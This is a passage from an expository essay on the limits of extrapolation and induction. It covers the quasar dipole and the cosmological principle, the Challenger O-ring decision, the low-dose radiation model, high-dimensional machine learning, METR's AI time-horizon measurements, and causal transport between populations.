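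*D* = [2 + *x*(1 + *α*)] × *v*/*c*,

where *v* is our speed and *c* the speed of light. The number *x* measures how quickly the count rises as we include fainter sources, and *α* measures how a source's brightness changes with frequency.

The most important data come from NASA's WISE satellite, which mapped the sky in infrared light. One WISE catalogue contains about 1.36 million quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies. *The CatWISE2020 Quasar dipole* (Bashir, Chingangbam and Appleby, 2025) gives *x* = 1.7 and *α* = 1.26 for this catalogue, and with these values the formula predicts an excess of about 0.7 per cent.

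Nathan Secrest and others measured more than twice that in 2021. In simulated skies, such a result occurred by chance about once in two million times, a significance of 4.9 sigma. Physicists usually want five sigma, or standard deviations, before they announce a discovery. Radio surveys also give too large an excess. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the cosmological principle with quasars*, cite a combination of three of them in which it was 3.67 times the expected size, at 5.4 sigma. Secrest and colleagues, who made several of the main measurements, combine quasars and radio sources to get about 6.4 sigma and conclude that the principle appears to fail.

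Others doubt the size of these figures. The quasar catalogue covers only 47 per cent of the sky, mainly because the Milky Way blocks the view, and on a partial sky other large patterns can pass for a dipole. Bashir and colleagues simulated this effect together with the natural clustering of quasars and reduced the significance to between 3.3 and 3.6 sigma. The probability of a chance result is still roughly one in two thousand or lower, and they could not explain the excess away. *Cosmic dipole tensions* (2025) cites an analysis of a similar sample that gave 5.7 sigma. These results come from much the same quasars, so the disagreement is mostly about how to model the errors. *Clustering properties of the CatWISE2020 quasar catalogue* (2025) was premature in declaring the anomaly's statistical significance "no longer in question", since the lower estimate appeared a month later.

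The satellite's scanning pattern is another possible cause of the excess, because the catalogue has too few quasars near the ecliptic poles, the two points perpendicular to the plane of Earth's orbit. *Wising up to CatWISE* (2026) reproduced this shortage by simulating how the satellite scanned the sky, but the excess remained. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Dipole Anisotropy in Newly Sampled AGN Population*, selected a new sample from the WISE data and found an excess 2.5 times the expected size, at 5.3 sigma. Because their sample comes from the same satellite, it is a good check on how quasars were selected but a poor check on the instrument.

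The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey that measures how much the expansion of space has stretched each quasar's light. Our motion should make this stretching slightly smaller ahead of us and slightly larger behind. Chen and colleagues used nearly 1.2 million DESI quasars and measured our speed as 444 kilometres a second, give or take 204, which agrees with the expected 370. But the uncertainty is so large that their result is also only about one and a half standard errors from twice the expected speed.

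*Measuring peculiar velocity and tomographic redshift dipole with DESI DR1 catalogs* (2026) also found agreement in the stretching of the light, but a simple count of the same quasars gave an impossibly large dipole. It attributed the large dipole to limited sky coverage and uneven completeness. That is plausible for DESI, but it doesn't show that the WISE count has the same fault. The two results would also fit a universe in which our speed is 370 kilometres a second and there really are more quasars on one side of the sky, which would count just as strongly against the principle.

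As of late 2026, several catalogues contain an excess that chance does not easily explain, and astronomers do not agree on the cause. Many are more inclined to suspect a catalogue than the principle, and Secrest and colleagues admit that nobody has a compelling theory to replace the principle. Blaming the catalogues does not yet amount to explaining everything away, because the proposed faults are specific and others can check them. The Euclid space telescope should eventually record about 1.9 billion galaxies, enough to make the random error some 60 times smaller than the expected dipole. The main worry will then be how well astronomers can correct for dust in our own galaxy.

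### Recognising a principle and judging it

People rarely announce that they are using a claim as a principle. The following are signs of it:

- They cannot name a finding that would make them give the claim up.
- They go on blaming the instruments or the other assumptions after separate checks have found nothing wrong with them.
- They use the claim to process the data that they then cite in its favour, as in the filled-in galaxy counts.
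- They weaken its wording whenever a counterexample turns up. Papaioannou describes how the cosmological principle began as a claim about nature and became a guide to research, in weaker and weaker versions.
- All their evidence comes from cases within reach, but they apply the claim to cases that are not.

None of these is a fault in itself. A careful experimenter also checks the apparatus first, and Pauli was right that an undetected particle carried away the energy missing from beta decay.

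There can still be good or bad reasons for keeping a principle. Poincaré judged principles by their fruitfulness, and thought that when one stops leading to anything new, experiment has condemned it without contradicting it. By this standard, Newton's laws did very well when they led astronomers to Neptune, but badly when astronomers used them to try to explain Mercury's orbit. The cosmological principle has been extremely fruitful, since cosmologists have used models built on it to explain the background radiation and the amounts of the lightest elements. This is a good reason to keep using it for the observable universe, but not to believe it holds beyond the horizon, because an observer in one of Manchak's patchworks would have had all the same successes.

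A principle should also fit with the other things we accept, so the conflict with inflation counts against applying the cosmological principle without limit. Measurements that rely on a principle should agree with one another. Two ways of finding the universe's current expansion rate give different answers, a disagreement called the Hubble tension. If it lasts, something in the standard model of cosmology is wrong, although it may not be the assumption of homogeneity.

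A principle is in the most serious trouble when it fails in the part that people can test. In 1948 Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold proposed the "perfect" cosmological principle, that the universe is the same at all times as well as in all places. *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology* (2025) recounts that Bondi's critic Gerald Whitrow denied that cosmology was a science, partly because supporters of different theories chose their versions of the principle on aesthetic grounds. But observation decided against the perfect principle. Nearly all cosmologists gave it up after the discovery of the background radiation in 1965 showed that the universe used to be very different. One well-supported contrary finding was enough to reject a claim about an unlimited stretch of time, most of which nobody could ever observe.

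The quasar counts could do the same to the ordinary cosmological principle. If the excess turns out to be a fault in the catalogues, the principle will have passed a hard test within our horizon but will remain untested beyond it.

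## Predicting outside the range of the data

The battery maker can test a battery at 60 °C, whereas nobody can observe what lies beyond the cosmic horizon. But people often need an answer before anyone has done the test, when all they have is a good fit to the data from 0 to 40 °C.

### Two curves with the same fit

Compare the curves

*y* = *x* and *y* = *x* + *c* · max(0, *x* − 1)²,

where max(0, *x* − 1) is *x* − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. Suppose all our measurements have *x* between 0 and 1. The extra term is zero there, so both curves give exactly the same values. At *x* = 3 the term is *c* × 2², so they differ by 4*c*. If *c* = 1, the first curve predicts 3 and the second predicts 7. Since *c* can be any number, the gap can be as large as we like.

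As with green and grue emeralds, more measurements of the same kind would not help us choose between the curves, because both predict them all equally well. Both curves also have a slope of 1 at *x* = 1, so there isn't even a visible corner there as a warning.

We might give the straight line a higher prior because it is simpler, but a good fit to the data does not strengthen that reason. Relationships that are linear within the tested range sometimes stop being linear outside it. A spring, for example, stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it until the weight is heavy enough to deform it permanently.

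### Assumptions that license the step

Independent knowledge of a curve's form can justify extending it beyond the data. Carbon-14 has a half-life of about 5,700 years, and nobody has watched a sample for that long. Physicists measure its decay over a short period and extend the result along an exponential curve, because they have followed many short-lived radioactive substances through dozens of half-lives and found that all of them decay exponentially.

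This assumption fails when the form holds only over part of the range, as with the spring. A single measurement far outside the range of the data is often the best check. Even if the form is right, small errors grow with distance. If we know that a line passes through the origin but are unsure of its slope by 0.1, we are unsure of its height by 0.3 at *x* = 3 and by 3 at *x* = 30.

If we don't know the form, we may still know how fast the quantity can change. Suppose its value is 10 at *x* = 1 and its slope is never steeper than 2, up or down. Between *x* = 1 and *x* = 4 the value can change by at most 3 × 2 = 6, so at *x* = 4 it must be between 4 and 16. This holds for a curve of any shape, but the interval soon becomes too wide to be useful. At *x* = 11 it runs from −10 to 30.

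The limit on the slope has to come from something an engineer can inspect, such as the capacity of a pipe, which caps how fast a tank can fill. The steepest slope in the data can't serve as the limit, because the curve may be steeper outside the observed region. In the example with *c* = 1, the second curve has a slope of 1 throughout the observed region but a slope of 5 at *x* = 3. Sudden changes, such as water freezing, break any such limit.

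A weaker assumption is that the quantity is *monotonic*, meaning that it never reverses direction. If batteries never become more reliable as they get hotter, their failure rate at 60 °C is at least as high as at 40 °C, but it could be anything up to 100 per cent. Monotonicity is more useful when the tests covered the harshest conditions, since a shelf that has held 40 kilograms should hold 20. We can look for reversals within the data, but one may begin just outside the tested range. Batteries do badly in both cold and heat, so someone who had tested them only from 0 to 20 °C might conclude that warming them always makes them more reliable.

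Finally, extrapolation can be justified when we know that the same mechanism operates inside and outside the tested range. Manufacturers often store batteries hot for a few months to find out how they will age over years, because heat speeds up the chemical reactions involved. But if a seal softens at 55 °C, a test at 60 °C mostly measures the effect of the softened seal. The manufacturer can check for this by opening some of the batteries to see whether the damage is the same kind that normal ageing causes, and by testing at several temperatures between normal and 60 °C.

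### The Challenger launch

In January 1986, on the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, NASA held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. The forecast for the launch was 31 °F, just below freezing. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the boosters, and some engineers thought the rings would seal badly in the cold. On earlier launches the joints had been at 53 to 81 °F.

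In *Challenger*, Cherry reprints an account of the discussion written by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989). The participants looked at a graph of the seven flights on which heat had damaged O-rings. The coldest of these flights had the most damage, but the warmest, at 75 °F, had the second most. The points formed a U shape, and they concluded that the record contained no evidence of a temperature effect.

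The graph left out the 16 flights without damage because the engineers thought those flights contributed no information. All 16 were at 66 °F or above. Across all the flights, O-ring damage occurred on all four launches below 65 °F but on only three of the 19 warmer ones. Course notes from Montana State University report a p-value of 0.005 for the slope of a straight line fitted to all the flights. This means that if temperature made no difference, a slope at least this steep would occur by chance about once in 200 times.

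Correcting the omission shows that cold mattered within the observed range, 53 to 81 °F. But 31 °F was 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch. To estimate the damage at that temperature, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve that keeps every probability between 0 and 1. Such a curve, fitted to the 23 flights, predicts damage to between one and two of the six main O-rings at 53 °F and to about five at 31 °F. The 95 per cent interval at 31 °F runs from about one ring to all six.

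Even that interval is too narrow if we doubt that the curve is S-shaped, because it allows only for uncertainty about the curve's position and steepness.

Damage to a ring did not always lead to disaster. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 per cent at 31 °F, and would have been at least 2 per cent if NASA had waited until the temperature reached 60 °F. One accident is not enough to tell whether the 13 per cent estimate was right.

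The decision did not depend on that figure, though. Thiokol acknowledged in its message to NASA that colder O-rings would be harder and take longer to seat. If cold only makes the rings worse, 31 °F would be at least as bad as 53 °F, which had produced the worst damage so far. Some participants wanted to wait until the temperature was above 53 °F, so that nobody would have to extrapolate. Thiokol instead told NASA that the temperature data were "not conclusive" and recommended launching on schedule. The lack of conclusive data about 31 °F was a reason to wait. Gas leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster, and the shuttle broke up in flight, killing all seven people on board.

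### Low doses of radiation

Studies of survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan have shown that high doses of radiation cause cancer. Nuclear workers and people who live near power stations receive much smaller doses. To estimate the risk to them, regulators generally use the *linear no-threshold model* (LNT), in which the added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) quotes the international radiation protection body's view that the survivors' risk is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligray, or roughly 10,000 millirem. By comparison, Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) gives the average American's exposure as 620 millirem a year, about half of it from natural sources.

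Below 100 milligray, any cancers caused by radiation are very hard to separate from other cancers. About 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. If a dose raised this to 20.5 per cent, a study would need about 100,000 exposed people and as many unexposed ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At a tenth of the dose, the linear no-threshold (LNT) model predicts a tenth of the effect, and the study would need a hundred times as many people, or about 10 million in each group. In a study that large, a very slight difference in smoking rates between the groups could hide the effect or imitate it.

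So the estimate for low doses depends on the shape of the curve. If a straight line and a quadratic curve give the same added risk at 1,000 milligray, the quadratic gives a tenth of the line's figure at 100 milligray and a hundredth at 10 milligray.

The survivor data do not settle which is right. Devanney, in *Annual radiation limits are biological nonsense and murderously inefficient*, quotes findings from the foundation that studies the survivors. He is a fierce opponent of LNT, as his title suggests, but the findings he quotes are relevant. The researchers fitted the curve

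added risk = *aD* + *bD*²,

where *D* is the dose, and found significant upward curvature. This counts against a straight line over the whole range. At low doses, however, *D*² is tiny, so if *a* is above zero the curve is nearly straight there and LNT is roughly right, with a gentler slope. If *a* is zero, low doses do almost no harm. For men, the curve with both terms was not significantly better than the one with *D*² alone (P = 0.11), so those data could not tell the two possibilities apart.

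The added risk at zero dose is zero by definition, and there are good data above 100 milligray, so estimating the risk from doses in between is, geometrically, interpolation. If risk never falls as the dose rises, the added risk from a low dose must be between zero and the added risk at 100 milligray. If the curve also bends upward all the way, a straight line between those two points gives the highest possible value. Some critics reject the first assumption because they believe in *hormesis*, which NRC's *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* defines as the idea that low doses are beneficial. The NRC found no compelling evidence for hormesis when it rejected petitions against LNT in 2021.

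Knowledge of the mechanism helps less than one might hope. Cells repair damaged DNA, which is a reason to expect small doses to do less than proportional harm, but biologists do not know how far this changes the long-term risk. The survivors also received their dose all at once, while workers build theirs up over years. Scientists allow for this by dividing the slope of the line by a correction factor, and the NRC says the right value for the factor is itself a matter of judgement. (Whether results from Japanese survivors apply to other populations at all is a separate question.)

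In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear no-threshold (LNT) model and consider fixed limits instead. That July, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory reported that studies had generally not found statistically significant harm below 10,000 millirem at low dose rates. They recommended raising the annual limit for the public from 100 to 500 millirem. But a non-significant result is hardly evidence against LNT if the study was too small to detect the effect that LNT predicts. The same weakness prevents the low-dose studies from confirming the model.

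The NRC published its proposed rule in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the commission concluded that the evidence does not support a threshold below which radiation is safe, and it kept the linear model. But it proposed dropping the requirement that operators keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even below the legal limits. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the Energy Department has already stopped using that standard.

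The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares the requirement to telling drivers to stay under the speed limit and also drive as slowly as is reasonable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that without it, companies will have less incentive to protect workers and the public. Texas Public Radio reports both views in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) and says the change could take effect early in 2027. The two men disagree mainly about cost and clarity. The linear model implies that every reduction in dose does some good, but it does not determine when a further reduction is too expensive.

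When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the linear no-threshold model for its current radiation rules in 1991, it said that nobody had firmly established whether low doses cause cancer, and it chose the model "as a policy matter". That is a defensible way for a regulator to set limits, but the model's predictions about low doses are still extrapolations.

### When the data have many dimensions

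It is easy to see where the data end when there is one variable, such as temperature, but harder when there are many. A common definition uses the *convex hull*, the smallest region that contains all the data points and the straight line between any two points in the region. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched round them. A prediction for a point inside the hull is *interpolation*, and one for a point outside it is *extrapolation*.

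Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 variables, new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data.

With enough independent variables, a new case will probably fall outside the observed range on at least one of them. Suppose we have measured 1,000 items on one variable and draw another at random from the same population. The new item is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,001, so the chance that it is neither the highest nor the lowest is 999/1,001, or 99.8 per cent. With 3,072 independent variables, the chance that it lies within the observed range on all of them is 0.998^3,072, or about 0.2 per cent. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, though they are not independent.

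Checking that a point lies inside the hull is stricter than checking the range of each variable, because a point can be within range on every variable and still be an unusual combination. Balestriero and his colleagues cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. When *d* is large, new points usually fall inside the hull only if the number of data points exceeds roughly 2^(*d*/2)/*d*. For *d* = 100, that is about 11 trillion points.

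Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images. The thousands of numbers in a picture might reduce to a few that matter, so they used a trained network that summarises each picture in 512 numbers. When they picked 10 of these numbers at random, 90 to 95 per cent of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images, depending on the dataset. With 30 numbers, only 0 to 14 per cent did. Yet networks of this kind classify new images well. The researchers concluded that whether new cases fall inside the hull is a poor guide to how well a system will do on them.

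Two earlier papers had described the problem. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) proposed the hull as a test but acknowledged that it becomes "ultimately useless" when variables outnumber observations. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) noted that high-dimensional data lie mostly near the edge of their region, so even new cases from the same source require extrapolation in this sense.

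One reply is to ask how far outside the hull a point lies. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that test images fall outside but calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited", since each pixel's brightness has fixed limits. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) discusses a similar remedy for engineers who use a fitted model to search for the best design. Keeping the search inside the hull may be too cautious, so they can add a margin around it. The margin is reasonable if the predicted quantity changes slowly, because the error is then small at short distances. But someone has to choose the margin, and distance in brightness values may have little to do with what a picture shows.

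A more basic reply is that the error rate on a random sample of test images applies, within the usual margin of error, to new images drawn at random from the same population, even if they all lie outside the hull of the training data. Whether an image lies inside the hull is therefore the wrong test of whether the error rate generalises to it.

Predictions can also fail inside the range of the data. If two training photographs, one of a cat and one of a lorry, are averaged pixel by pixel, the result lies exactly halfway between them and is therefore inside the convex hull of the training data. It may still look unlike any image the system was trained on. Similarly, low doses of radiation lie between zero and the higher doses whose effects have been measured, but their own effects are still unknown.

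Cao (2025) argues in *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* that when a chatbot invents a reference, it is extrapolating beyond its training data rather than malfunctioning. That may be true, but on the hull definition nearly all its correct answers are extrapolations too, so calling the invented reference an extrapolation does not explain why it is wrong. As with the emeralds, it is more useful to ask which differences from the old cases matter, though for a network with thousands of inputs, often nobody knows.

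### A test that runs out of hard tasks

Sometimes the data range over a single quantity, such as task length, and the difficulty of predicting outside that range is easy to see. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system can do. It times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the AI system. It then fits a logistic curve relating the system's chance of success to the time the experts needed. The system's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

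To locate that point, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, including long ones that the system often fails. Its recent measurements are close to the length of the longest tasks in its set. The set has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026). Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so the upper end is more than twice as long as any task in the set. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it put a notice on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite".

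The choice of curve matters here as well. A logistic curve is sensitive to how often a system fails very easy tasks, so a few failures on short tasks can move the estimate at many hours. METR found that for recent models, other reasonable curves lowered the 50 per cent horizon by up to 35 per cent and raised the 80 per cent horizon by up to 100 per cent. (It does not report a 99 per cent horizon, which would require many more tasks, because failures that rare are hard to measure.)

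If longer tasks are generally harder, a system that still succeeds on most tasks near the top of the tested range has a time horizon at least that long. METR needs longer tasks to set an upper limit.

People also extend METR's results forward in time, which raises the two-curve problem again. The horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but the early part of an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, looks almost the same as an exponential. METR fits an exponential because it has seen no sign of slowing, and warns that when only the early part of an S-curve is available, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it levels off. The exponential is a sensible summary of the period it covers, but extending it by several years requires a reason, beyond the good fit so far, to think that whatever has driven the growth will continue.

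## Applying a result to a different population or setting

Regulators apply the evidence from Japan's atomic-bomb survivors to nuclear workers in America, whose diet and medical care are different. So even if we knew exactly how the survivors' health risks varied with radiation dose, we would need a further reason to think that the same relationship holds for the workers.

Scientists and governments often have to apply results to a different population or setting, because they can seldom study the people they want to know about. They test chemicals on rats to protect humans, and try a welfare programme in one town before extending it to a whole country.

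### The extrapolator's circle

The simplest policy is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a known reason why it should not. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this simple induction in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). According to Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, the policy has the odd consequence of letting us extrapolate most freely where we know least, because the less we know about two populations, the fewer differences between them we know of.

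A better policy is to check that the target resembles the study population in the respects that matter, but this check can make the original study unnecessary. Suppose a trial in one population shows that a treatment X causes an outcome Y by changing Z. To find out whether X also causes Y in a second population, we could check there that X changes Z and that Z changes Y. But then we would already know that X causes Y there, and we would not need the first trial. If we skip the check, we are only hoping that the populations are alike. Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*. Critics of animal experiments similarly argue that to know rats are a good model for people, we would already have to know how a substance affects people.

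In *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, Khosrowi (2021) argues that the extrapolator's circle is a matter of degree. Evidence from the target may make the original study almost, but not entirely, redundant. One way to judge how much the study contributes is to ask how much our conclusion, or our confidence in it, would change if the study had found the opposite.

Someone who only wants to know what will happen in the target need not worry about this, because she already has her answer. It matters more to people who fund expensive trials hoping that governments elsewhere can use the results.

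### Steel's way out

Steel thinks we can escape the circle because we don't have to study the whole mechanism in the target. In *comparative process tracing*, researchers work out step by step how a cause produces its effect in the population they can study. They then compare that population with the target only at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the result.

His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from moulds that grow on food. It causes cancer in rats, but experiments did not find this effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxin get more liver cancer than others. However, Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, notes that hepatitis B, a major cause of liver cancer, was also common in the populations that researchers had observed. Researchers could not ethically test aflatoxin on people, so they needed to know whether people respond to it more like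 rats or more like mice.

The stage at which the body processes a substance is a good one to compare across species, because it often determines whether the substance causes cancer. Rats, mice and people all process aflatoxin in two phases. The first phase is similar in all three species, though it is faster in mice. In the second phase, mice neutralise the poison extremely well, but rats and people do not.

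In rats, processed aflatoxin attaches to DNA in liver cells, and these cells have unusually many mutations of one kind. Human cells in a dish developed the same kind of mutation. Steel concludes that the rat is the better model.

Sometimes a single late stage is enough. Suppose the mechanism in rats is

exposure → A → B → C → D → cancer,

and that exposure can only affect cancer through D. If exposure also changes D in people, then no difference at A, B or C was large enough to block the effect, and we don't need to examine those stages. We rely on the rats only for the last step, from D to cancer. That step still needs some support, such as evidence that D is harmful in many species, but nobody has to give a person cancer to obtain it. (The philosopher Julian Reiss doubts that the aflatoxin research really avoided the circle.)

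The method mainly answers a yes-or-no question. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, explains Steel's theorem, by which we can conclude that aflatoxin raises the risk of cancer in people if the mechanism runs without interruption in at least some of them and has no parts that work against each other. If one pathway caused cancer and another prevented it, we could not tell which was stronger just from knowing that both exist.

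Steel roughly estimates the size of the effect from the amount of DNA damage. Human cells had more damage than rat cells, which suggests that the risk to people is at least as great as the risk to rats. But Trott points out that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living animals, which might explain the difference.

### Policies that nobody has tried there

In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, so the question was what had caused the cancer. A government considering a new policy needs to predict an effect that has not happened yet. Khosrowi argues that comparative process tracing seldom helps with this if researchers use only the statistical data that economists prefer.

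Suppose free mosquito nets reduced malaria in one region, and we want to know whether they would do so in another, where nobody has ever had a net. The nets work only if people hang them properly, and some communities have used them for fishing instead. In the first region, we can check whether households with more nets hang more of them and whether those that hang them get less malaria. In the second, no household has a net, so there is no variation to analyse. We could create variation by handing out nets there, but then we would see the effect on malaria directly and would not need the first trial.

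Data on similar past policies in the region might help, but only if we can assume that the new policy will work in the same way.

Khosrowi recommends using other kinds of evidence, which economists have been reluctant to consider. Researchers could catch mosquitoes in the second region and test the insecticide on them. They could also ask people there what they would do with a free net, or consult someone who knows the local customs. People may be too confident that they will follow instructions, or may say whatever they think will get them the nets. It helps to ask them about their neighbours as well as themselves, and to compare several sources. People also can't be expected to predict some effects, such as what deworming would do for children's results at school.

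Such evidence seldom provides an exact number. It does avoid the circle, because interviews can't show how much the nets reduce malaria, and we still need the first trial for that.

When interviews are unreliable, a small pilot seems a good way to find out whether people will use bed nets. A charity could give out nets in a few villages and count how many are hanging a month later. This wouldn't measure how much malaria the nets prevent, so the charity would still need the original trial, but it would rely on it less.

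A policy can also change the setting so much that earlier findings no longer apply. Steel describes an irrigation project that allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first both labourers and landowners were better off. But growing two crops meant harvesting quickly, and landowners found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire people. The labourers lost wages, along with the feasts and harvest bonuses that landowners had provided to secure workers. Even a careful and entirely correct study of the first few harvests could have given a misleading forecast.

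Sometimes, though, a government can make the target more like the experiment. In the early 1990s, as the US Federal Communications Commission prepared to auction broadcasting licences, researchers tested several sets of auction rules in laboratories. Russo recounts that the commission adopted one of these sets for its 1994 auction, which went as expected. The commission could impose the tested rules on real bidders, whereas a health ministry can't easily stop people from fishing with their mosquito nets.

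### Reweighting by the target's composition

If an effect differs between groups, and the groups make up different shares of the two populations, we may be able to calculate the effect in the target. Suppose a training course raises the test scores of younger people by 10 points and those of older people by 2 points:

| | Effect of the course | Share of study population | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
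| Younger people | 10 points | 80% | 30% |
| Older people | 2 points | 20% | 70% |

Suppose a treatment improves scores by an average of 10 points in one group and 2 points in another, both in the study and in the target population. If the first group makes up 80% of the study, the average effect there is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points. If it makes up 30% of the target population, the average effect there is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points. Someone who applied the study's average to the target population would expect nearly twice the true benefit.

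Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, write this calculation as a *transport formula*:

*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P*\*(*z*), summed over all groups *z*.

The asterisk marks the target population, and do(*x*) means that someone sets the treatment to *x*, as in an experiment, instead of letting people choose it. The chance of outcome *y* under the treatment in the target is the average of the chances found for each group in the study, weighted by the size of each group in the target. This calculation doesn't require an experiment in the target, because a census can supply the group sizes.

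The formula is valid only if members of the same group respond the same way in both populations. If older people in the target population gain 5 points instead of 2, the true average there is 6.5, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake.

The assumption can fail when the groups are only a stand-in for the characteristic that determines how people respond. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, that characteristic is age, but researchers record language skills instead. Suppose that in the study every younger person speaks the language well and every older person speaks it badly, and that the effect is 10 points for good speakers and 2 for poor ones. In the target only 30 per cent speak it well, so the formula again gives 4.4.

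If the target has more older people than the study, 4.4 is right. But the target may have the same age mix as the study, and fewer good speakers because many of its younger people haven't learned the language yet. Language skill makes no difference to the course's effect, so the true average would still be 8.4, and reweighting would introduce an error. The recorded data would be the same in both cases, so to choose between 4.4 and 8.4 we have to know why the target has fewer good speakers.

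The formula also fails if the treatment changes which group people are in. Suppose a drug prevents heart attacks only by lowering cholesterol. If we compare treated and untreated patients whose cholesterol ended up the same, the drug will seem to do little or nothing, and no reweighting of these comparisons will recover its benefit. Pearl and Bareinboim derive a different formula for some such cases, which weights the groups by how common each cholesterol level is among people in the target population who take the drug.

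To find out which formula applies, researchers draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They then add a marker pointing to each variable that may arise differently in the two populations. The first training example has a marker on age but none on test scores, so they assume that people of a given age respond alike in both populations. A set of rules then determines, before anyone collects data, whether the effect in the target can be calculated. If every variable has a marker, we can learn nothing about the target from the study.

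The diagrams make the assumptions visible, though they don't supply the knowledge we need to draw them. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Ending a paper with a warning that its results may not generalise doesn't help readers decide whether they do, even if it sounds careful.

Khosrowi objects that checking the assumption can lead back into the circle. Suppose smaller classes help pupils more when teachers are better, so that the effect of a smaller class is

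*b* + *g* × (teacher quality).

We can measure teacher quality in the target and put it into the formula, but we also need *g*, the extra benefit from each step up in quality, to be the same there. The most reliable way to check would be to vary class sizes in the target, which would itself answer the original question. Sometimes even the direction of an effect differs between places. Extra lessons may help pupils in one place but make pupils in another lose confidence, because their classmates look down on them for needing the lessons.

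EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, is less strict. It says this kind of adjustment is often reasonable, as long as theory gives no sign that another factor is distorting the comparison between groups. It adds that the strongest evidence comes from experiments that also assign the second factor at random, for example by giving some classes better teachers. That would make *g* more reliable for the schools in the experiment, but we would still need a reason to think *g* is the same elsewhere.

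### Bismuth and wax

The reason may come from general knowledge about the kind of thing in question. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences:

- Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do.

Chemists measure the melting point of a few samples of bismuth and accept that all bismuth melts at that temperature, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties. Nobody should accept an inference of the same form about wax, however many samples melt at 91 °C, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which can melt at different temperatures.

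According to Norton's *material theory of induction*, facts of this sort license every inductive inference, which he sums up as "All induction is local." He argues that no general rule does so, because a rule broad enough to cover all subjects is either false or too vague to use. For example, a rule that we may generalise about "uniform" things requires us to say what counts as uniform, and for that we need to know about the particular materials, such as bismuth and wax.

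The fact that justifies a generalisation may have exceptions. Samples of an element generally have the same melting point, but sulfur has several forms with different melting points. Someone relying only on the rule "some are, so all are" would not know to check which form a sample has. Norton thinks scientists reduce the risk in an inference by relying on a particular fact instead of a general rule, and then collecting evidence about that fact. Before chemists could tell elements and compounds from mixtures, they found it hard to know which properties of a substance would be the same in every sample.

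The theory also suggests when the extrapolator's circle is harmless. We don't have to melt a new piece of bismuth to know its melting point, because we can identify it by other means and then rely on what chemists know about elements. In the mosquito net example, the insecticide is like bismuth, since it is the same compound in both regions. Households are more like wax because their habits can be very different, so local evidence about them is most useful.

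### The regress objection

The facts that justify a generalisation need support of their own, like any assumption behind an inductive inference. For example, the claim that samples of an element are alike is itself a generalisation, so it needs another fact to justify it, and so on.

Norton replies that this regress differs from the one that threatens general rules. If we justify a rule of induction by a second rule, and the second by a third, we soon run out of rules that anyone has ever used. A fact about elements, however, is supported by ordinary chemistry, which is supported in turn by more chemistry and some physics. In 2003 he left open where these chains end. They might stop at plain facts of experience, and he argued that nobody had shown the regress to be infinite or harmful.

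*The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* argues that the facts that license a generalisation need not be more general than its conclusion. Critics suspected that they must be, so that each would need a still more general fact to support it, without end. Norton answers with the conservation of energy, which is about as general as a law can be. In a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, the physicist Hermann Helmholtz supported it by going through falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric currents. The support came from many narrower results, such as James Joule's measurements of how much heat a given amount of mechanical work produces.

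The critics also ask how such a process could begin if every inference needs a fact that we don't yet have. Norton answers that scientists may adopt the fact as a provisional hypothesis, provided they later find independent support for it.

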